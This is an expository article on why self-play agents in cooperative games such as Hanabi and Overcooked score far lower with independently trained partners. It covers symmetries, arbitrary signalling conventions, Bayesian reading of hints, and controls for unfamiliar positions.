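# Cross-play failures as evidence that self-play agents encode their own conventions

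## Hanabi, self-play and cross-play

In self-play, a game-playing program learns by playing with copies of itself. In cooperative games, where all players win or lose together, self-play often produces agents that score close to the maximum with their copies but very badly with agents from a separate run of the same training method. Pairing agents from separate runs is called cross-play.

A standard example comes from the card game Hanabi. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest learning method for the game. The agents came from separate training runs, and some also had different network architectures. They averaged about 24 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but under 3 with one another. In one example of how they lost points, an agent used a hint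 about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner misread it and played its second card.

### The game

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster et al., 2019) proposed it as a benchmark for AI research, and most work on cross-play has used the two-player version. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and earns a point for every card on a stack, for a maximum of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand except their own.

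On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in a partner's hand that matches it. The hint must be true, and it costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token, and draw a new one.
- Play a card. If it is the next one its colour needs, it goes on the stack. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

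Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but in their games with human partners, Hu and colleagues let the team keep the points it had already scored. Bard and colleagues say this choice may matter considerably for unfamiliar partners but little in self-play, where partners don't misread each other.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team in two-player Hanabi can give at most 29 hints. It starts with eight hint tokens and can recover at most 17 by discarding and four by completing stacks. The team has 25 cards to play, each with a colour and a rank to establish. One hint can point out several cards, but Bard and colleagues conclude that the literal content of the hints cannot fully identify every card that has to be played. To get a high score, players therefore have to infer more from hints than their literal content.

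Human players get more from a hint than its literal content by asking why their partner chose it. In a four-player position that Bard and colleagues discuss, the first player could tell the second about the 1s in their hand, but one of those is a yellow 1 that the team doesn't need at that point. The first player instead points out the second player's only red card, which is also a 1. The hint literally gives only the card's colour, but the second player can infer that the card is safe to play, since there was little other reason to mention it.

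Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. In the same position, the first player tells the third, "you have a 2". The card is a red 2, which does not fit yet, but the third player will probably take it for the white 2, which does, and play it. The second player sees this mistake coming and reasons that the first player would invite it only if the second player held the red 1, probably as the most recently drawn card. The second player plays that card, the third player plays the red 2, which now fits, and the team has played two cards for one token.

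Both examples rest on reasoning that a thoughtful stranger could reconstruct, but the rules don't require this. HatBot, a hand-written program in Bard and colleagues' comparison, works out a recommended move for every other player, adds up the numbers of those moves, takes a remainder, and gives the hint its table assigns to the result. Each partner can see every hand except their own, so they can subtract the other players' recommendations and recover the one meant for them. The colour or rank in the hint has almost nothing to do with the message. In five-player games HatBot averages 22.56 points, compared with 16.80 for the best learning agent that Bard and colleagues tested with that many players, but it depends on every player using the same table of meanings.

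### Policies, seeds and self-play

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. For the agents discussed here, the rule is a neural network. Its input describes the visible cards, the hints and some or all of the earlier moves, and its output determines the agent's next action. The usual notation is $\pi(a \mid \tau)$, the probability of action $a$ given the history $\tau$.

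In Hanabi, each player's reward is the team's score. No agent can gain at its partner's expense, so a bad result in cross-play cannot come from a conflict of interest. If $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ is the average score when policy $\pi^1$ plays in the first seat and $\pi^2$ in the second, self-play searches for the pair with the highest $J$.

That search often uses a single network in every seat, which speeds up learning. Both of the general-purpose learning methods in Bard and colleagues' study did this, and one also gave the network a label for its seat so that some division of labour could develop. Separate networks can also be trained together as a team, and the term self-play covers both approaches. With separate networks, though, the partner that an agent fits so well is strictly speaking a different agent, so "knowledge of itself" is a less obvious description of what the agent has learned.

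A seed is the random starting point of a training run. It typically fixes the network's initial weights, the order of the cards in each practice deck and the exploratory moves the agent tries. Training one method with two seeds produces two independently trained agents, even if the code and settings are identical.

Training from different seeds is also an easy substitute for having different teams build agents from the same written description, which researchers would prefer. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the substitute is fair, using the cooperative game Yokai and other-play, a variant of self-play designed to discourage arbitrary conventions. They varied details of the code such as the learning-rate schedule and the initialization of the weights, kept the eleven versions that played competently, and trained each from eight seeds.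 Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points with each other, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one game and one method, and plain self-play may behave differently.

### The cross-play matrix

Cross-play means taking agents from separate training runs, giving them no further training, and recording their joint score. With $S$ seeds the results fill a square table. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the average score when the agent from seed $i$ takes the first seat and the agent from seed $j$ the second. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and everything off the diagonal is cross-play. In a form equivalent to the one Wolski and colleagues give, the two averages are

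$$\overline{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} M_{ii} \qquad\qquad \overline{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij}$$

and the cross-play gap is $\overline{SP} - \overline{XP}$. Here is a small table with invented numbers for three seeds of a Hanabi agent:

| First seat | Second seat: A | Second seat: B | Second seat: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.0 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 23.7 | 4.0 |
| C | 21.0 | 4.0 | 24.3 |

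The diagonal averages 24.0 and the six other entries average 9.0, a gap of 15.0 points. However, no pair scores close to 9. A and C average 20.5 over the two seatings, while the four entries that involve B average 3.25. B's unusual play lowers four of the six cross-play results. The average alone does not distinguish this from a group in which every pair is mediocre, so it is worth looking at the whole table when a paper prints it.

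Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give a starker example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Robots that meet head-on have to swerve, and each team learns through self-play to swerve either left or right, with the direction settled at random. When robots from separate runs meet, they crash half the time. If each robot always swerves the same way, this is an average over pairs, and any given pair crashes either every time or never.

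Wolski and colleagues interpret a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a sign that agents rely too heavily on arbitrary conventions formed in training. This is the usual interpretation, and it is clearly right for the robots. In a game as complicated as Hanabi, it is an inference, because the score doesn't show why two agents failed together.

### What counts as a convention

The robots' swerving also fits what philosophers mean by a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that most of the philosophical discussion starts from David Lewis's 1969 analysis. Lewis was concerned with recurring situations in which people need to match their actions, such as choosing a side of the road. On his account, a regularity in how they act is a convention if everyone follows it and expects everyone else to, if they all have roughly the same preferences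 about the possible outcomes, and if each wants everyone to follow it provided that nearly everyone does. There must also be an incompatible regularity that would have served as well if people had followed it. Driving on the right meets this condition because people could have driven on the left instead. Eating has no such alternative, so it is a regularity but not a convention. All of these conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

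Only some of these conditions clearly apply to a pair of Hanabi agents. The agents follow a regularity, and other regularities would have worked. Their shared reward satisfies the condition on preferences, if a network can be said to have preferences. Expectations and common knowledge are much harder to find. A network trained to discard its first card after a certain hint may simply respond that way, with nothing inside it that amounts to expecting anything of its partner.

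Some philosophers think Lewis asked for too much. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked the common-knowledge condition, and Tyler Burge denied that people who follow a convention need to know it has alternatives. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a point of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language would still be conventional because they could have learned another just as easily. A self-play agent that has only encountered one set of signals is in a rather similar position.

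Research on Hanabi uses a less demanding definition, in which a convention is a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its literal content and works only if both players follow it. Bard and colleagues add that, for trained agents, even this use of the term is a convenient shorthand. The agents learn a policy without explicitly encoding any conventions, and researchers identify a pattern in the policy and call it a convention.

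### Meeting a stranger

Two research problems deal with partners who have not trained together, and they differ in what an agent may do once it has met its partner. Ad hoc teamwork is the older of the two. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that can cooperate with many types of teammates without coordinating beforehand. The agent may learn about its teammates during play. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes a common approach in which the agent has a set of hypothetical partner types and updates the probability of each as it watches its partner. Bard and colleagues recommended a similar setup for Hanabi, in which an agent is first shown ten games that its future teammates played among themselves. The learning agents in their experiments could not use such games,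 so Bard and colleagues measured plain cross-play instead.

In zero-shot coordination, an agent must play well the first time it meets a partner that someone else has trained separately by the same agreed method. Hu and colleagues introduced a procedure for this, which Treutlein and colleagues made more precise. Each participant trains a whole team with the agreed algorithm and keeps only one agent, and the kept agents then play a single game together. Treutlein and colleagues would further limit the agreement to high-level ideas, with no shared seeds, parameters or code. Each agent's policy is fixed after training, so a network with memory can react to what its partner did earlier in the game, but it isn't retrained and sees none of the partner's play beforehand.

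The terminology is not settled. Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have the same reward, but Hu and colleagues' distinction between the two is more useful for interpreting cross-play scores. In cross-play, the agents have fixed policies and no information about each other, so the score depends on what they learned in training.

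SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi player, tracks what each player can deduce about the cards, and its code assumes that everyone at the table follows SmartBot's own rules. When Bard and colleagues tried it with one of their trained agents, the agent made moves that SmartBot's code treated as impossible, and SmartBot crashed. Nobody wrote such an assumption into the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, yet they too play well only with partners who share their rules. Does their failure with other partners show that such an agent has stored knowledge of itself? If so, is that knowledge only a way of responding that happens to suit a copy of the agent, or does some state inside the network represent the agent's own policy?

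## How self-play produces conventions that only copies can read

Private conventions can develop when a game has several equally good ways to play and training settles on one of them by chance. The agents then learn to interpret each other's moves according to that convention, so they misread a partner whose training settled on a different one.

### Symmetry

Suppose someone reprinted a Hanabi deck with every red card blue and every blue card red. The deck would have the same number of cards of each kind, and a team could score exactly what it could before. Any of the five colours can be swapped with any other, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign the colours, including the original. The ranks cannot be swapped, because some have more cards than others and each stack has to be built in order.

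A symmetry is a relabelling of a game's states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged. The formal definition uses the standard model of a cooperative game with hidden information, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In this model the game is always in some state $s$, and each player sees only part of it. The players' joint action $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, and everyone receives the same reward. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, consider a mapping $\phi$ that pairs each state, observation and action one-to-one with another of the same type. The mapping is a symmetry if it takes legal actions to legal actions and if, for all $s$, $s'$ and $a$,

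$$b_0(\phi(s)) = b_0(s) \qquad\qquad T(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = T(s' \mid s, a)$$

$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s', s, a) \qquad\qquad O(\phi(s)) = \phi(O(s))$$

Here $b_0$ is the probability of starting in a given state, $T$ is the probability of moving to the next state, $R$ is the reward and $O$ is what the players observe. Swapping red and blue in Hanabi meets all four conditions. A shuffled deck is as likely as the same deck with the two colours swapped. A red 3 fits on a red 2 just as a blue 3 fits on a blue 2, and it earns the same point. A player who would have seen a red card in their partner's hand sees a blue one after the swap.

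A symmetry also turns one policy into another:

$$\phi(\pi)(a \mid \tau) = \pi(\phi^{-1}(a) \mid \phi^{-1}(\tau))$$

The relabelled agent translates its observations into the old labels, finds the action the original agent would take, and translates that action back into the new labels. If the original plays its newest card after a red hint and discards its oldest after a blue one, the relabelled agent plays its newest card after a blue hint and discards its oldest after a red one.

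If both partners are relabelled in the same way, their score stays the same:

$$J(\phi(\pi^1), \phi(\pi^2)) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$$

The proof is that every possible game between the original pair has a relabelled counterpart that is just as likely with the relabelled pair and earns the same reward. This argument does not apply to $J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$, where only one partner has been relabelled. In the example, the first agent gives a red hint to get a card played, but its partner discards one.

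Forkel and colleagues call a policy symmetry-equivariant if every symmetry leaves it unchanged, and symmetry-breaking otherwise. An agent that reacts differently to red and blue hints in otherwise identical situations breaks the colour symmetry. If the 120 colour relabellings of such an agent are all different, they are 120 policies with the same self-play score. If training were equally likely to end at any of them, two runs would agree one time in 120.

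Treutlein and colleagues use a broader definition that also allows the players to be swapped. It covers choices such as which of two identical robots gives way. But Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Off-Belief Learning* that symmetries don't account for every arbitrary choice. A Hanabi team could use colour hints to mean "play this" and rank hints to mean "keep this", or the other way round. No symmetry turns one system into the other, because colours and ranks have different roles in the game. Players who follow different systems will still misunderstand each other.

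### How an accident grows

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten identical levers without communicating, and get one point if they choose the same one. Strangers can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average. Two agents that train together can learn to choose the same lever every time and earn the full point.

The reason is that a lever pays in proportion to the chance that the partner picks it. With only two levers, A and B, the arithmetic is easy to follow. If the first player pulls A with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, their average score is

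$$J = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The first player's average reward is $q$ for choosing A and $1-q$ for choosing B, a difference of $2q - 1$. This difference is also the slope of the expected score with respect to $p$, so gradient ascent changes $p$ in proportion to it. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) gives a general formula for two-action games that reduces to the same expression when the levers are identical.

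Now suppose that both players happen to start with a 51% chance of pulling A. A pays 0.51 and B pays 0.49. If each player raises its probability of pulling A by half the difference in payoff, up to a maximum of 1, training goes like this:

| Step | Chance of pulling A | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.501 |
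| 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.551 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.705 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

The lean towards A doubles at each step, because each player's lean makes A more profitable for the other. Real training uses much smaller steps. If the players moved by a hundredth of the difference instead of half, they would need 198 steps, but they would still settle on A. If they had started at 49%, they would have settled on B in the same way. At exactly 50% the slope is zero, so the players would stay there until a random disturbance, however small, moved them towards A or B.

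With ten levers, two agents from separate runs have a one in ten chance of having settled on the same lever, in which case they always score together. Otherwise they never do. Hu and colleagues ran 30 seeds of a variant in which one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Their self-play agents scored a full point with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues computed the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from sampled games, so the runs presumably diverged because of their random starting policies. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) describes two agents that chose different one-point levers as having equivalent policies, since swapping the two levers turns one policy into the other, but these agents still score nothing together.

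A mismatch can also lose points. Forkel and colleagues describe a three-action game in which two players get 2 points if they both choose the first action or both choose the second. They lose 2 if one picks the first and the other the second, and they get 1 if either player picks the third. The best self-play teams earn 2 points with their own partners, but when players from a large population of such teams are paired at random, they average 0, less than the 1 point they would get by always choosing the third action.

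This problem doesn't arise when agents learn chess or Go through self-play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, as Treutlein and colleagues note. Two training runs may produce different styles of play, but an optimal policy does no worse against an unfamiliar optimal opponent than against a copy of itself. This isn't guaranteed in cooperative games, where two policies that are each optimal with their own copies may do worse when paired with each other.

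Repeated play makes the problem much less serious. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) discusses a game in which two players have to pick the same colour but cannot tell several of the colours apart without prior agreement. If they play repeatedly, respecting the game's symmetries doesn't hurt them. Treutlein and colleagues mention an older method that works in such cases. The players choose at random among the equivalent actions until they match. In zero-shot coordination the players have a single game, so they can only do this if the game is long enough and their policies already include the procedure.

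### Reading a signal through its sender

Choosing a lever sends no message, but Hanabi players also have to interpret their partner's hints. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a hint's literal content would be just as informative if the partner had chosen the hint at random. Any further information the hint conveys depends on how the partner chooses hints.

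Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the whole history of a game. For a single card $c$ and hint $h$ it comes to

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{\pi(h \mid c)\, P(c)}{\sum_{c'} \pi(h \mid c')\, P(c')}$$

The probability of a card given a hint is proportional to the card's prior probability times the probability that the sender's policy $\pi$ gives that hint for that card. A player who doesn't know $\pi$ therefore can't calculate this probability.

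As an example with invented numbers, suppose a player already knows that their newest card is green and gives it a 30% chance of being playable. Their partner now hints "green" again. The hint's literal content is always the same, but how it changes the player's estimate depends on when the partner gives it. If the partner gives it 90% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. If the partner uses the hint to mark cards for discarding, with the two percentages reversed, the chance falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or under 5%. If the partner gives the hint equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 30%.

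This is also why an agent in the earlier example played a card when its partner's hint meant "discard". Playing the card would have suited the partner it had trained with.

A network can learn by trial and error to respond to a given sender roughly as if it were using Bayes' rule, without explicitly calculating the probabilities. Hu and Foerster rely on recurrent networks, which carry information from one move to the next, to learn an implicit summary of what the history reveals. They think these networks probably don't recover the exact probabilities.

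### The cat/dog game

A small signalling game from *Off-Belief Learning* combines the arbitrary choice with the problem of reading it. In the version that Forkel and colleagues use, Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob cannot see it. Alice has four options:

- signal "on", which is free;
- signal "off", which is also free;
- reveal the pet to Bob, which costs the team 3 points;
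- bail out, which ends the game with 1 point.

Unless Alice has bailed out, Bob then either guesses "cat" or "dog", scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 1 point. In the original version, revealing the pet loses 5 points and Bob gets 0.5 for bailing out, but the problem is the same.

The best a pair can do is to use the free signals as a code. Alice can signal "on" for a cat and "off" for a dog, or the reverse. Bob has to read the signals in the same way:

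| | Bob reads "on" as cat | Bob reads "on" as dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice signals "on" for a cat** | 10 | −10 |
| **Alice signals "on" for a dog** | −10 | 10 |

When Bob sees "on", the formula gives a probability of 1 that the pet is a cat under the first code and 0 under the second. A Bob who has learned the first code is therefore wrong every time he plays with an Alice who uses the second, which is worse than guessing. If half of all training runs end with each code, random pairs average 0 points, less than the 1 point they would get if Alice bailed out at once. When Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play pairs for *Off-Belief Learning* and matched every Alice with every Bob, about half of the combinations scored 10 and the others −10.

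The training objective doesn't favor either code because the game has a symmetry that connects them. Swapping "cat" and "dog" everywhere, including in Bob's guesses, while leaving the signals alone keeps the rules the same and turns each code into the other. The equation for relabelled pairs therefore implies that both codes have the same self-play score, which is what training maximizes.

A code can start by accident, as the choice of lever did. Suppose Alice signals "on" for 51% of cats and 49% of dogs, and "off" the rest of the time. After "on", the pet is 51% likely to be a cat, so Bob gains 0.2 points on average by guessing "cat" and loses 0.2 by guessing "dog". Bailing out scores higher than either guess until the chance of a cat after "on" passes 55%. But an agent in training tries all its options, and whenever Bob does guess after "on", "cat" works slightly better. As Bob comes to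 favour "cat" over "dog", Alice scores more by signalling "on" for cats, so she does it more often, which makes the signal more reliable for Bob.

Once a pair has settled on a code, it is hard for them to switch to the other one, because a series of small improvements won't get them there. If Alice alone switches, the score drops from 10 to −10. If they both gradually shift to the other code at the same rate and Bob keeps guessing, they pass through a point where the signals carry no information and the average score is 0.

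Bob also has no incentive to allow for other senders. If he treated both codes as equally likely, he would learn nothing from "on", a guess would be worth 0 on average, and he should bail out for 1 point. That would be sensible with a stranger, but with the Alice he trains with it would lose him 9 of the 10 points he could have had, so training discourages it. The self-play score $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ has no term for any other Alice, and Bob never plays a game in which caution about the code would earn him more points.

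Random exploration makes Alice's signals less reliable, but not by enough to make Bob cautious. If she follows the first code but picks one of her four actions at random 20% of the time, she signals "on" for 85% of cats and 5% of dogs. Bob should then be about 94% sure of a cat when he sees "on", far above the 55% he needs. His remaining doubt is about whether the signal was random, not whether Alice is using the opposite code. The Simplified Action Decoder, which produced the Hanabi agents that did so badly in cross-play, removes even this doubt. During training, it shows each agent the move its partner would have made without exploring. This makes the partner's code easier to learn, whichever code it is.

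A game of Hanabi contains many such choices, and they can build on each other. *Off-Belief Learning* gives the example of a team that has a signal for "this card is playable". A player who receives the signal can show the partner that another action is more urgent by taking that action instead. A partner who doesn't know the first convention can't interpret the second.

### Copies and training partners

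Agents can develop such conventions without playing copies of themselves. The game's symmetries are there however the agents train, and although an accidental preference needs two agents learning together to grow, they can be different agents. In the two-lever game, suppose the first player starts with a 53% chance of pulling A and the second with 49%. Under the same rule as before, the first player moves down to 52% because its partner slightly favours B, and the second moves up to 52% because its partner favours A more strongly. Both then converge on A.

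Philosophers and game theorists study the same process in signalling games where the sender and receiver are separate learners. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a simple model with two states, two messages and two actions. If the states are "cat" and "dog", the sender has an urn for each, starting with one "on" ball and one "off" ball. The sender draws a ball to choose a signal, and a success adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. After a single success with "on" for a cat, the chance of "on" for the next cat rises from a half to two thirds. The receiver also learns by reinforcement. Here too, two codes work equally well, and the two learners share no network or urns.

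Sharing one network changes learning in the lever game. Both players always have the same preferences among the levers, so they never start out in disagreement, and the slope of the score is twice as steep because each change to the network affects both players. Sharing helps less in the cat/dog game, because sending "on" for a cat and guessing "cat" after "on" are responses to different inputs, and a single network could easily learn one without the other. The reward trains the two responses to match, as it would with separate networks.

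A receiver need not resemble a sender to learn its code. If Alice's policy were fixed and only Bob were learning, he would still learn to read her signals, and he would still misread an Alice with the opposite code. To read a sender's signals, he needs to have trained with that sender or with one that uses the same code.

However, copying does matter for whether an agent can play with itself. In Hanabi, each player both gives and receives hints. Suppose that two separate networks, one for each seat, train together. The first might give hints in one code and the second in another, with each learning to read the other's code. They would play well together, and nothing in their shared reward would push them to use the same code. But if the first network then played both seats, it would misread its own hints, because it had learned to read only the second network's code. When a single network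 fills both seats during training, this can't happen in the same way, because the network learns to read hints given by its own policy.

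## How badly independently trained agents play together, and why

How well agents from separate training runs play together depends a good deal on the learning method. Bard and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with two general-purpose methods. Agents from different runs were badly incompatible under one method but nearly interchangeable under the other.

### Actor-critic agents and Rainbow agents

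The incompatible runs came from the Actor-Critic Hanabi Agent (ACHA), a method that adjusts the policy directly and learns to estimate how many points are still to come. Bard and colleagues ran it 50 times on the two-player game with identical settings. About a third of the runs stalled below 15 points, so for the cross-play test they kept only the ten best agents, all of which scored at least 20 with copies of themselves. Each pairing played 1,000 games. Scores fell sharply whenever two different agents played together, and some agents averaged almost no points with every partner. Scores also fell sharply in four-player games when one agent joined three copies of another.

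Bard and colleagues also tabulated how often each action follows another, which gives a rough picture of what the hints mean. After a hint of any colour, one ACHA agent discards its fourth card between 37% and 45% of the time. Another agent uses different colours to tell its partner which card to play. Rank hints also point to different cards in different runs.

The other method, Rainbow, learns to estimate the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its training runs look similar. After a hint about 1s, 2s or 3s, one Rainbow agent plays its newest card 47% to 52% of the time, and a second 48% to 54%. Rainbow agents give colour hints a quarter to a third as often as ACHA agents, and Bard and colleagues found no sign that particular colours had special meanings.

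Bard and colleagues offer two guesses, neither of which they tested, about why the Rainbow runs are so similar. First, a Rainbow agent remembers only the last action, which rules out many of the strategies that an agent with a longer memory could learn. Second, Rainbow begins with a lot of random exploration, and games played at random end with all three lives lost. The estimated values therefore drift towards zero, so runs with different seeds in effect start learning from the same place.

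They also didn't measure how well the Rainbow runs play together. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, trained five more Rainbow agents and measured this. Averaged over their table, the agents score 18.6 with their own copies and 18.8 with each other, so there is no cross-play gap. But the agents did very badly with simple hand-written players. Canaan and colleagues had hoped that the lack of a gap meant the agents were relying on the literal content of hints, in which case they should have played well with those players too. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation* (2023) reports similarly poor play between Rainbow agents and agents with different strategies.

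Agents can therefore have conventions even when the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores is small. The Rainbow agents seem to have one, "a rank hint means play your newest card", but the agents from every run learn it, so it does no harm until a Rainbow agent plays with a different kind of player.

### Twelve agents from one method

Hu and colleagues' most striking results came from twelve Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) agents, trained with three seeds for each of four network architectures. They had every pairing play 10,000 games. They also trained twelve agents with a variant of SAD that adds an auxiliary task, predicting whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

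Forkel and colleagues provide a more recent comparison with independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), a standard method that improves each player's policy in small steps. IPPO includes an entropy bonus, which rewards players for keeping their choice of actions partly random. The results below are for a low entropy bonus. A later section covers higher settings, which give very different results.

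| Method | Players | Agents trained | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2 | 12 | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 2 | 12 | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| IPPO, low entropy | 2 | 4 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| IPPO, low entropy | 3 | 4 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| IPPO, low entropy | 4 | 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| IPPO, low entropy | 5 | 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

These six sets of agents perform about equally well in self-play. The auxiliary task adds a tenth of a point in self-play and 15 points in cross-play. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards, which would make them rely less on private meanings.

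Cross-play scores fall with more players partly because Forkel and colleagues fill every seat with an agent from a different run, so in a four-player game each agent has to interpret the moves of three unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, three bad plays can also reduce a team's whole score to zero. Two agents could therefore average as little as 0.31 even if they interpreted most of each other's hints correctly.

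SAD agents can also score much higher than 2.52 in cross-play. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their seeds, and these averaged 14.12 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues mention a self-play agent they downloaded for another test, which scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, although they had picked it for its good cross-play. The mixture of architectures among the twelve SAD agents behind the 2.52 result can't fully explain the lower score, because Hu and colleagues report that no SAD agent coordinated with any other, including the two that shared its architecture. Something else in the training set-up must matter, but the published results don't identify it.

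### What the hints mean to each agent

To find out how the agents had failed, Hu and colleagues measured how often each action by one player was followed by each possible action by the partner. They put these frequencies in $P(a_t^i \mid a_{t-1}^j)$ matrices, with a row for each action and a column for each response. They built each matrix from 1,000 self-play games and printed the part that shows how agents respond to hints by playing or discarding. For each method, they compared the agent that had done best in cross-play with its worst partner.

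For SAD, the two matrices differ greatly. The example of the fifth-colour hint that made a partner play a card instead of discarding one comes from this comparison. Misreading a hint this way does more harm than missing it, because the team loses a life and possibly a card it needed.

The matrices average over every situation in which a hint occurs, so they can't show whether a hint's meaning depends on the state of the stacks or on earlier hints. Hu and colleagues also chose the worst partner on purpose, so the example shows how much two agents can differ, not how much they usually do.

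Agents can also attach different meanings to hints without losing many points. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents, in which each agent practised only with others in its population. Agents from different populations averaged about 20 points together, compared with about 23.5 within a population. The matrices showed that the two populations used colour hints very differently, but this lost them few points because they seldom gave colour hints.

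### Failing without a convention

*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines compatibility "in terms of return alone", meaning the score, and uses the cross-play matrix to identify the conventions in a group of agents. This is convenient for training an agent that plays well with all of them. It is a risky way to find out why two agents failed, because agents can fail together for reasons other than conflicting conventions.

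Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, distinguish three causes of a cross-play gap. Some training runs may have produced poor players. Others may have produced policies that play very well in familiar positions but badly in unfamiliar ones, including those created by a partner who moves a little differently. The third cause, which Gessler and colleagues call a "true coordination challenge", is that the agents' conventions are incompatible, and it applies only when the first two do not.

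The Button Game, a variant of the cat/dog game, illustrates the problem of unfamiliar positions. Alice sees the pet and has to press one of $N$ buttons, each of which lights one of $2N$ bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one pet and even for the other, so she can't send a wrong or ambiguous message. Bob only needs to learn which pet odd and even stand for.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, each an Alice and a Bob, in self-play, and the pairs failed when they swapped partners. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had seen only a few of the bulbs and never learned how to respond to the rest. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices. The cross-play matrix of the self-play pairs looks as if they had learned incompatible codes, although the rules of the game fix the meaning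 of every bulb.

Whether this counts as a convention depends on the definition. *ConventionPlay* informally describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that is enough for them to coordinate if they know it, and "Alice always presses button 3" might qualify. It doesn't qualify if a convention has to give an action a meaning beyond its literal content. The distinction matters because a Bob who has the wrong code for "on" has learned something about a particular sender, whereas one who has never seen bulb 7 hasn't learned enough about the game.

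### Testing for unfamiliar positions

Overcooked is a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, prepare soup and earn points for each dish they deliver. Researchers often use a simplified version to study how agents coordinate with humans and other agents. Both cooks can see everything, so neither has hidden information to pass on.

Gessler and colleagues noticed that trivial things could make agents fail in a public demonstration of the game. When a human player left plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, even though it could do everything the next soup required. This doesn't look like a misunderstanding between partners, so they designed a control to measure how much of the cross-play gap comes from unfamiliar positions.

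The control works as follows:

- Pair all ten agents with one another, let them play, and save every tenth position.
- Train each agent in self-play as usual, but start its practice games from positions drawn at random from this collection.
- Repeat the process ten times during training, while keeping the total amount of practice the same as in ordinary self-play.

The agents encounter the positions that independently trained partners would lead them into, but they train only with themselves. If the gap between self-play and cross-play scores disappears, unfamiliar positions were the main cause, since no agent has had a chance to learn another's signals.

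In two of the five standard kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already cooperated with strangers almost perfectly. The other three gave these average scores:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with added positions | Cross-play with added positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

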